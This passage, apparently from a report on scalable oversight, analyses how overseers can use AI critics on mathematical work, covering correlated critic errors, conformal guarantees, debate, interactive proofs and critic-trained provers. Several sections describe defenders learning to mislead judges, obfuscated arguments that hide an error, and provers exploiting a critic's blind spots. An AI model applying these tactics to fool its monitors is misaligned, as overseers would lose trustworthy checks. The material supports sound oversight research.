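Any such correction requires enough scored cases. An overseer who read the forecasts of 80–89% above as 37.5% would be relying on three successes in eight attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

This range is a 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate q in n cases, it contains every true rate p that satisfies

|q − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

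The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors, the distance that the observed rate should stay within about 95% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues in MathErrataBench, which gives an interval of about 86% to 99% for its recall. A critic at either end would be good, but with the 6% base rate and 10% false alarm rate assumed earlier, about one in 100 passed papers would still contain an error at 86% recall, compared with one in roughly 1,200 to 1,400 at 99%. That difference matters to an overseer deciding whether to skip a human review.

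A critic with a perfect record may still have a substantial miss rate. If a critic misses a share m of errors, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a critic with no misses in n cases could still plausibly have a miss rate close to 3/n. If GPT-6 Astra had found all 47 serious issues, a miss rate of 6% would still have been plausible. To bring this upper limit on the miss rate down to 1%, a critic would have to find about 300 serious errors without missing one. At MathErrataBench's rate of 47 serious issues in 200 preprints, collecting that many would take almost 1,300 preprints.

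These formulas treat the cases as independent draws from the kind of work the overseer will receive. Several issues in one paper may be valid or invalid together, which makes the effective sample smaller. No formula can correct for errors missing from the record because nobody noticed them.

### Whether more critics help

An overseer who doubts one critic might consult a second. Suppose both have 77% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and the base rate is 6%. If they make mistakes independently, each flag multiplies the odds of an error by 7.7, and two flags raise the probability to 79%. If the second critic is a copy of the first, its flag adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 33% reached after the first flag. Real pairs fall between these cases. For example, if the second critic repeats 90% of the first one's correct flags and half of its false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds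 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability rises to 47%.

The errors of the 11 models tested on MathErrataBench were far from independent. Individual miss rates ranged from 22.6% to 78.4%, and the product of all 11 rates is 0.00084. If the models had missed issues independently, all 11 models would have missed about 0.6 of the 717 issues, but they all missed 72. All 11 also found the same 32 issues, compared with less than one expected under independence.

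The extra models still helped. GPT-6 Astra missed 162 issues, and the other ten models together found 90 of them. If the models' misses had been independent, those ten would have found all but about one. But adding models also adds false alarms. If 11 models each independently flag 10% of correct papers, 69% of correct papers will get at least one flag.

Critics may miss the same errors because they share a blind spot, perhaps from similar training. But some errors may be hard for every critic, so even critics developed separately will miss the same ones. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and any critic misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and any critic misses 90%. Each critic then misses 50% of errors overall, and multiplying those overall rates would imply that two critics both miss 25%. But they both miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% of all errors.

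Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for backup software in 1985, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it in terms of difficulty. Translated to critics, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen critic misses a given error. Averaged over errors,

P(two critics both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

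The first term is the answer under independence, and the second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative. In the example, 0.41 = 0.25 + 0.16. With eleven such critics, about 16% of errors would escape all of them, compared with 0.05% under independence. The 72 issues that every model missed are 10% of the total, so differences in difficulty could explain them without any shared blind spot.

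People show the same pattern. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program without consulting each other, and ran each version on a million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together much more often than independence predicts, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even so, according to Littlewood and colleagues, three versions combined by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

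To look for shared blind spots, researchers have to allow for difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

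Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72%, but the independence model predicted about 94%. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. This favours shared blind spots over difficulty as the main explanation, though the correct answer on these items is the annotators' majority view, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

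Stronger models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation across the frontier judges tested. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how weaker models performed, which may not capture what is hard for strong ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of AI verifiers used in training, could not separate the effect of difficulty from other causes of shared error.

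An overseer can add a different kind of checker to help with a shared blind spot, but an error that is hard for everyone may need more time or a specialist. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones. The weaker models made more varied mistakes, and the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strongest models (93.3%).

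### Guarantees from scored cases

Conformal methods use scored cases to set a decision rule with a guaranteed limit on its error rate, even if the critic is badly calibrated. Suppose a critic gives each paper a suspicion score, and an overseer has the scores of 19 papers she knows to be flawed. She sends every new paper to a specialist unless it scores below all 19. If a new paper is flawed and comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 flawed papers is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new paper therefore has a 1/20 chance of scoring lowest, so her rule will miss at most 5% of flawed papers on average. The limit still holds with a poor critic, but the threshold may be so low that nearly every paper goes to the specialist.

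*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies related reasoning to an AI judge that can decline to answer. It uses human-labelled cases to set an uncertainty threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the cases the judge decides stays below a chosen limit. The remaining cases go to a person.

The argument about the 20 papers relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the scores would be equally probable in any order. This fails when the kind of work changes, for example when a critic tested on mathematics papers is given a research plan. Smaller changes can break it too. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a rule on arithmetic problems with a 5% error target, then applied it to school word problems from GSM8K, where the error rate was 14.8%. Updating the critic can have the same effect. If the new version gives every paper a lower score,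 all the flawed papers may fall below the old threshold. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proves that a mismatch of this general kind can make the guarantee fail every time.

In principle, an overseer could allow for the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a conformal limit weakens by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With a distance of 0.2, a 5% limit becomes 25%. But the distance has to account for how the critic's scores relate to real errors, which nobody can measure in a domain without a verifier. The overseer also can't rely on an alarm to detect the change, since *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the usual conformal warning signal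 can look normal even after a drastic change.

Overman and Bayati avoid the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the rule as results come in. Their method, published in May 2026, chooses among several actions an AI agent could take, one of which must be known to be safe. Weaker models score the actions, and the system penalises each action according to how much its scores differ from those of the safe option. A number λ sets the weight of this penalty. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

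λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the target loss rate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 5%, one harmful outcome raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Adding up the updates from time 0 to time t gives

average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1))

Above some value L, the penalty is so heavy that the system always chooses the safe option. Losses then stop and λ comes down again, so it can never exceed L + η. It follows that

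average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The extra term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate, whatever order the cases arrive in and however they change.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software repairs by an agent that was sometimes instructed to insert a security vulnerability. With a 5% target, 5.0% of the chosen patches carried a vulnerability, compared with 55.0% when the system always chose the agent's most thorough patch. But the share of repairs that worked fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, close to the 12.0% that always choosing the safe option would have achieved. The limit applies only to the long-run average, so Overman and Bayati do not consider it well suited to very rare catastrophes.

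This guarantee can still hold when the kind of work changes, but only if the system eventually learns whether each decision caused a loss. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability. If results arrive up to D decisions late, the limit rises by only D/(t + 1), but the system cannot correct for results it never receives. Another AI model could estimate the losses instead, but any consistent bias in its estimates would remain in the result. If that model detects only half of the harmful outcomes, the system can hold the rate of detected ones to 5% while the true rate is 10%.

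## How a less capable overseer can use a critic

A correct flag helps an overseer only if she can tell it from a wrong one. In the earlier example of 100 proofs, the critic raised 24 flags, of which 16 were right. If the overseer examines them and accepts three-quarters of both the right and the wrong flags, she accepts 12 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted flags are right, the same share as in the original 24, and she has dismissed four real errors. If she had instead accepted 15 right flags and 2 wrong ones, 88% of the accepted flags would be right.

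People sometimes reject correct flags. In *LeanSide* (2026), students wrote proofs with the help of a system that translates each step into Lean and reports problems. The system told one participant that the norm of a matrix (a measure of its size) was "not a defined operation". Confident that the matrix had a norm, the participant searched the web, found an AI-generated answer beginning "Yes, you can", and read no further. The system then reported a problem with the next step, that a matrix cannot equal a single number. This prompted the participant to return to the search result, see that it applied only to specific norms, and accept the first flag.

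The procedures below try to reduce a dispute to something the overseer can check for herself. A single claim will serve to compare them. In the course of a long proof, a model states that multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives the matrix C. Each entry of C is a sum of 1,000 products:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀₀b₁₀₀₀,ⱼ

Checking all million entries takes a billion multiplications. Suppose the only error is in row 412, column 87, where the model gives 5,301 instead of 5,310. The table counts the multiplications left to the overseer, which stand in for the proof steps she would have to read.

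| Procedure | Who speaks | What the overseer checks | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nobody | Every entry | 1,000,000,000 |
| Single critique | A critic, once | The flagged entry | 1,000 |
| Consultancy | One adviser, answering her questions | The entries she asks about | 1,000 per entry |
| Debate | A defender and a critic | One disputed product | 1 |
| Interactive proof | The model, answering random challenges | A random combination of all entries | 1,000,000 per check |

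### A single critique

The critic reads the three matrices and flags the entry in row 412, column 87. The overseer works out that entry and gets 5,310, so the claim is false. She has to trust her own arithmetic, but not the critic. If the critic flags nothing, she has no guarantee that the claim is true.

A critic can also hide an error by repairing it. LeanSide sometimes corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose, and verified the corrected step. Students caught these slips because LeanSide also showed them, in ordinary language, the statement it had verified, which differed from their own.

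The overseer loses time checking wrong flags. If she checks a false alarm about one entry, she does 1,000 multiplications and learns nothing about the other 999,999. If a flag takes time t to check and a share p of flags are right, she spends an average of t/p for each real error she confirms. At half an hour per flag, that is 45 minutes when two-thirds of flags are right and two and a half hours when one-fifth are. GPT-6 Astra raised fifteen flags per paper on MathErrataBench, which would take her seven and a half hours to check.

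An overseer who cannot refute a wrong flag may discard the whole proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems in which a critic reviews each draft. On one problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, but human referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. On another, the critic accepted a solution that the referees rejected because it relied on an unproved technical claim. When the researchers later gave that solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised the gap as substantial after seeing a human solution, which an overseer would not normally have.

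Marro and colleagues reduce the human workload by having a panel of AI judges examine each flag first. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands. People see only the flags on which the judges disagree, along with the evidence and a short exchange between the critic and the model it criticised. The resulting model rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. But AI judges often make the same mistakes, so a unanimous panel can still be wrong, and no person would review the flag.

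### Questioning one adviser

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the overseer questions it. Here the adviser defends C, and the overseer may ask for the working behind any entry. Her chance of checking the incorrect entry is 1 in 10,000 if she picks 100 different entries at random, and may be zero if she lets the adviser suggest where to look. Consultancy guarantees nothing unless the adviser is honest, and researchers use it mainly as a baseline for other procedures.

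Accepting the adviser's answer every time is a hard baseline to beat when the adviser is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this with people who knew that the AI was usually but not always correct. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's first answer.

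Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most for oversight, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful, which may be why the list did not help.

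The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it. Another ten people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, but the group was so small that individual ability could explain this.

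Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the overseer can.

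None of these questions were mathematical. The models are now old, but their age matters less because the bias is in the people. This bias may have less effect in mathematics, because an overseer who computes 5,310 has a result that directly contradicts the adviser, whereas a web search usually finds support for both sides.

### Debate

Debate adds an opponent. The model that produced C becomes the defender, and a critic tries to show that C is wrong. For the matrix claim, a debate could run as follows:

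1. The critic disputes the entry in row 412, column 87.
2. The defender splits its sum of 1,000 products in two. It gives 2,600 for the first 500 products and 2,701 for the rest, and the overseer checks that these add up to 5,301.
3. The critic picks the half that it considers wrong.
4. The defender splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds a single product remains, for which the defender has given, say, 7 × 9 = 54.
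5. The overseer multiplies 7 by 9, gets 63, and rejects the claim.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong too, so an honest critic can trace the error down to a single product. If C is correct, an honest defender gives true totals throughout, and a dishonest critic ends up disputing a true product. The overseer reaches the right verdict as long as at least one side is honest and can work out which half contains the error. The debate can't expose a mistake that both models make, because they won't disagree about it.

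Most debates are about arguments that can't be divided so neatly into parts, and the overseer has to weigh what she reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It tested five pairs of AI models, in which the stronger model played both debaters and the weaker one judged. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

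In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the small model gpt-oss-20B had verified the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Instead, it accepted the critic's objection and summarised it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest measuring, before relying on a critic, whether it outperforms the overseer and whether the overseer still checks its claims.

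Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these tests. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, so a single critique would have done as well with less work. This is consistent with the matrix example, where extra rounds help because each one halves what the overseer has to check. Additional speeches don't help her in this way if they leave her with the same thing to check.

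Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on competition-style mathematics, with models trained to persuade a weaker judge. Without a critic, the defender learned to mislead the judge, whose verdicts became steadily less accurate. Adding a critic kept the verdicts accurate for much longer. But in preliminary runs the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether debate exposes a faulty proof of a true result.

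### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

The matrix debate requires the critic to find the wrong half in every round. A dishonest defender can try to construct an argument that makes this impossible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines the obfuscated-arguments problem as one in which the defender breaks its argument into parts, only one of which is wrong, and neither side can feasibly work out which.

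For example, suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when N is the product of two 300-digit primes. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the defender divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 100 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Ninety-nine of these assertions are true. Both models know that one must be false, because quick tests show that N is not prime. But to find the false one, the critic would have to locate the factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. If the critic has to pick a range to dispute, it will probably pick a true assertion and lose the debate, even though it is right that N is not prime.

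In this case the overseer could ignore the argument and run a primality test herself. The problem is serious when she has no such shortcut, which could easily be true of a long argument about a research plan.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of naming the false part. In the example, it can give every range 99%. The defender must then pick an estimate and state whether it is too high or too low. Suppose, for simplicity, that the defender gains the size of the estimate's error if it gets the direction right and loses the same amount if it gets the direction wrong. If it picks a range at random and answers "too low", it has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, which averages out at zero. The defender therefore gains nothing by hiding the error, and the overseer can still use the critic's estimates to expect one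 false assertion in the hundred.

This reasoning holds only if the defender can't find the false part either. The protocol also needs the argument to be stable, so that very small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, and many proofs are not stable in this sense.

Marro and colleagues' protocol handles obscure arguments by shifting the burden of proof. A critic may object that an answer cannot be checked with the effort available because crucial steps are missing or unexplained. If the judges agree, the answer fails, even though nobody has shown it to be wrong. This protects an overseer against obfuscation, but it also rejects some correct proofs that are terse or hard.

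### Interactive proof

An overseer who cannot count on an honest opponent can use random challenges instead. In an interactive proof, a weaker verifier chooses challenges at random for a powerful but untrusted prover to answer, which makes a false claim unlikely to pass.

Spot checks of single entries would save the overseer very little on the matrix claim. To have a 95% chance of finding the one wrong entry, she would have to check 950,000 different entries. That is 950 million multiplications, almost as many as the full calculation requires. A method named after Rūsiņš Freivalds does far better. The overseer writes down a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones. If AB = C, then

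A(Br) = Cr

Since r contains only zeros and ones, computing Br and Cr takes only additions, and multiplying A by the column Br takes a million multiplications. If A(Br) and Cr differ, the claim is false.

The wrong entry in row 412, column 87 is off by 9, so changing the 87th number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in that row by 9. The sides can therefore agree for at most one of the two values, and the false claim passes with a probability of at most one-half. Five independent checks reduce this to at most 1 in 32, or about 3%, and require five million multiplications. This method can catch an error that spot checks miss because every entry of C can affect the result.

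The guarantee holds however clever or dishonest the model is, as long as it has fixed C before the overseer chooses r. A failed check does not show where the error is, so she may still want a critic to find it. The method also assumes that she makes no mistakes.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* removes that last assumption. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly. Even if every botched check results in a pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

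q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The overseer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every pass. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. With q = 1/2, c = 99% and δ = 5%, each pass multiplies the value by about 1.98, and the threshold is 20. The value is about 15 after four passes and 30 after five, so she accepts the claim after the fifth pass.

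More checks also give a reviewer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. In the paper's matrix example, five Freivalds checks limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% when a person multiplies the matrices directly and may make a mistake in the long calculation. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is lower, at 91.1% instead of 93.8%. These figures assume rates of human error that nobody has yet measured for this kind of review.

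The paper's experiments involve no people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it, without the prescribed random checks, so the guarantees do not apply. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers without a revision and 15% of the wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that it faced a smaller model. A conversation that resembles an interactive proof can therefore work reasonably well on moderately hard questions but fail on harder ones, where the overseer most needs help.

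### Computations that include human judgement

Freivalds' method relies on the exact definition of matrix multiplication. Much of the work that needs oversight includes steps that can't be defined exactly, like asking a lawyer whether a clause is acceptable. Theorists model such a step as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer without any explanation. Classical interactive proofs generally fail when a computation uses an oracle. Debate can handle oracles, but it requires a truthful debater.

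*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) gives protocols that need only one model, which may be dishonest. In outline, the model carries out the whole computation and commits to the answer it received at each oracle call, for example by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list. It then proves, by established methods, that these answers lead to its stated result. Finally, the overseer picks a few calls at random, puts the same questions to the real oracle, and compares the answers. The protocols are "doubly efficient", meaning that an honest model can run them in a feasible time and the overseer does far less work than the full computation requires.

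The guarantee requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. To prove a false result, a model must then falsify more than that share, and s random checks miss all the false answers with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ˢ. If ε is 10%, 29 checks bring this probability below 5%, whether the computation consults the oracle a thousand times or a million. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if the result depends on every answer, the overseer has to check them all. Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial, for which a single query is enough.

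*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the cryptography with the overseer's ability to return an AI model to an earlier state, which she could not do with a person. The overseer saves a copy of the model's state just after it has settled on its answers. She asks for one answer, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot tailor its replies to one another. This guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not reset.

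Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task where a small image classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation takes a majority vote over many guesses. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to about 67 million, the overseer's median number of queries to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. They point out that for a plain majority vote, the overseer could have sampled about as many guesses herself and done without the model. They also selected images for which the vote was robust, and did not count the work of saving and restoring the model.

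Robustness is a poor fit for mathematical proofs, because one false step among 10,000 can ruin a proof. An expert who reads 29 random steps will miss that step 99.7% of the time. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows how to rewrite a fully formal proof so that a few random checks are likely to expose any false theorem. But someone would first have to formalise the proof, and Lean could then check it without the rewriting.

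Both protocols also require the overseer to know what computation she wants done. Chen and colleagues say in their conclusion that their verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it, and they leave open how to verify a task that nobody can describe. The overseer in the rewinding protocol also starts from a description, which in the general case she has to read through once in advance. For the matrix product, the description is one line long, and for a formal proof it consists of the rules that Lean's kernel applies. The research manager with the sixty-page report could describe how to rerun its statistics, but she could not write down a procedure that, if carried out correctly, would settle whether the company should change how it trains its next model.

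## Mathematics written by AI and filtered by AI critics

When an AI system writes a proof, its developers can have an AI critic check the draft before any person reads it. The overseer then sees only proofs in which the critic found no serious fault. She is in a similar position to the manager with the sixty-page report, because AI produced both the work and the check.

Developers use critics in three ways. They can use a critic to choose which finished drafts to keep. They can run it in a loop, where the writer revises the draft in response to the critic's objections and resubmits it. Or they can train the writer with the critic's scores as the reward, which changes how the writer produces later drafts.

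### Filters and loops

A filter's approval is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when few of the drafts are correct. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of flawed proofs and 10% of correct ones. If 90% of the drafts are correct, 98.8% of the proofs it passes are correct, but if only 5% of the drafts are correct, that share falls to 32%.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google mathematics agent in which one part writes a solution, a second criticises it and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the critic approves the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. All three parts run on Gemini models and work in ordinary mathematical prose, so the critic can approve a solution that is wrong.

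Feng and colleagues found that a model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing if it checks the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest this may be because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

A loop of writing and critique ends when the critic finds no more errors. The writer can reach that point by fixing an error or by rewording the passage until the critic no longer notices it. Searching through many drafts adds to the risk that an error survives. The largest search described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In each round, the system takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, and writes a revised proof for every pair. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof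 passes all 64 critiques.

A full search can produce up to 8,256 proofs of one problem. If one flawed proof in a thousand could pass all 64 readings, the search would contain about eight of them on average. A filter strict enough for ten drafts may therefore be too lax for thousands.

### A critic's score as the reward

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, also uses a critic to train its prover, the model that writes the proofs. The critic, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

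To train the critic, mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs on the same scale. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the critic's, the critic earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its answer is in the required format. But a critic can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the critic's reports. It judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward became

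R_critic = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and its ratings were also part of the critic's reward. Some of the gain may come from reports that the meta-verifier rates highly but an expert would not.

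The prover's reward is at first just the critic's score. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the critic could easily find flaws. They added a reward for honest self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

Here R_Y = s is the critic's score for the proof, s′ is now the score the prover gives its own proof, and Z is the prover's written assessment. The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that the format is correct and that the meta-verifier gives full marks to any assessment whose score matches the critic's.

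| Proof | Critic's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, critic notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, critic notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed, critic misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, critic misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting the flaw raises the prover's score if the critic detects it, but lowers its score by 0.24 if the critic misses it. The formula therefore rewards the prover for agreeing with the critic, which is the same as honesty only when the critic is right.

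### Why a prover can learn its critic's blind spots

In this kind of training, the prover writes several proofs of each problem, and training makes the proofs with higher rewards more likely. As a simple model, suppose each round multiplies the probability of a kind of proof by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t rounds, the ratio between any two kinds a and b is

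pₐ(t) / p_b(t) = (pₐ(0) / p_b(0)) × e^(ηt(rₐ − r_b))

If two kinds earn the same reward, their ratio never changes. The table applies this to an invented prover on one hard problem.

| Kind of proof | Before training | Reward | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 1 | 33% |
| Flawed, critic misses it | 10% | 1 | 67% |
| Flawed, critic catches it | 85% | 0 | almost 0% |

The prover is now right a third of the time, up from a twentieth, but its reward makes it look as if it is always right. Before the prover was trained, the critic caught 85 of every 95 flawed proofs, a recall of 89%. The critic has not changed, but it now catches almost none, so an overseer who relied on the 89% would be badly misled.

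The model may overestimate the critic because it treats each problem separately. A correct proof usually needs an idea specific to the problem, whereas a trick for getting past the critic, such as hiding the hard step in a long calculation, may work on thousands of problems. Training could then favour the trick over correct proofs.

Shao and colleagues try to prevent this by retraining the critic on the prover's newest work. At first, experts labelled the new proofs. In the last two rounds, the labelling was fully automatic. The critic reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every objection. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the objections that came with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no objections at all, the proof counts as correct. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or refers it to an expert.

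Repeated reading works well for errors that the critic sometimes notices. If the critic has a 5% chance of noticing an error on each reading, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is less than 4%. But if the critic never notices a certain kind of error, a proof with that flaw will be labelled correct, and the next critic will train on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

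### Evidence from training

The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues come closest to showing this directly. In them, the defender learned to mislead the judge that rewarded it.

Training on final answers offers broader evidence, since a reward that depends only on the answer acts like a critic that reads only the last line. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models trained this way reach right answers through invalid arguments. Some models check a handful of cases and treat the pattern as proved, and others cite theorems that do not exist. These studies show that the reward left such errors in place, but not that it made them more common.

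Yang and colleagues also tested how easily someone can earn this kind of reward without a proof. An undergraduate with modest competition experience tried three datasets that turn proof problems into questions with checkable answers. With a one-minute limit, the student got 84% right on a dataset of inequalities by trying special values. On the other two, the student got 70% in five minutes by looking for counterexamples and 40% in fifteen minutes by considering simple cases. A model in training could discover the same shortcuts.

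Proof-RM is a variant of DeepSeek's critic that requires fewer resources. To label its training proofs, three AI models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They grouped these proofs by source, prompt and the model that wrote them, had people check a sample from each group, and dropped any group in which the human and AI verdicts differed too often. This produced 20,904 labelled proofs in about 100 hours, less than a tenth of the time that checking each one would have taken. The method cannot correct an error that all three models miss unless people happen to check that proof.

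The critic's reward depended only on whether its true-or-false verdict matched the label. After long training, its accuracy sometimes collapsed, usually after its reasoning had become repetitive and incoherent. Yang and colleagues suspect that careless reasoning often reached the right verdict by luck, and that the reward then reinforced it. The same process reinforced errors in the invented prover's proofs.

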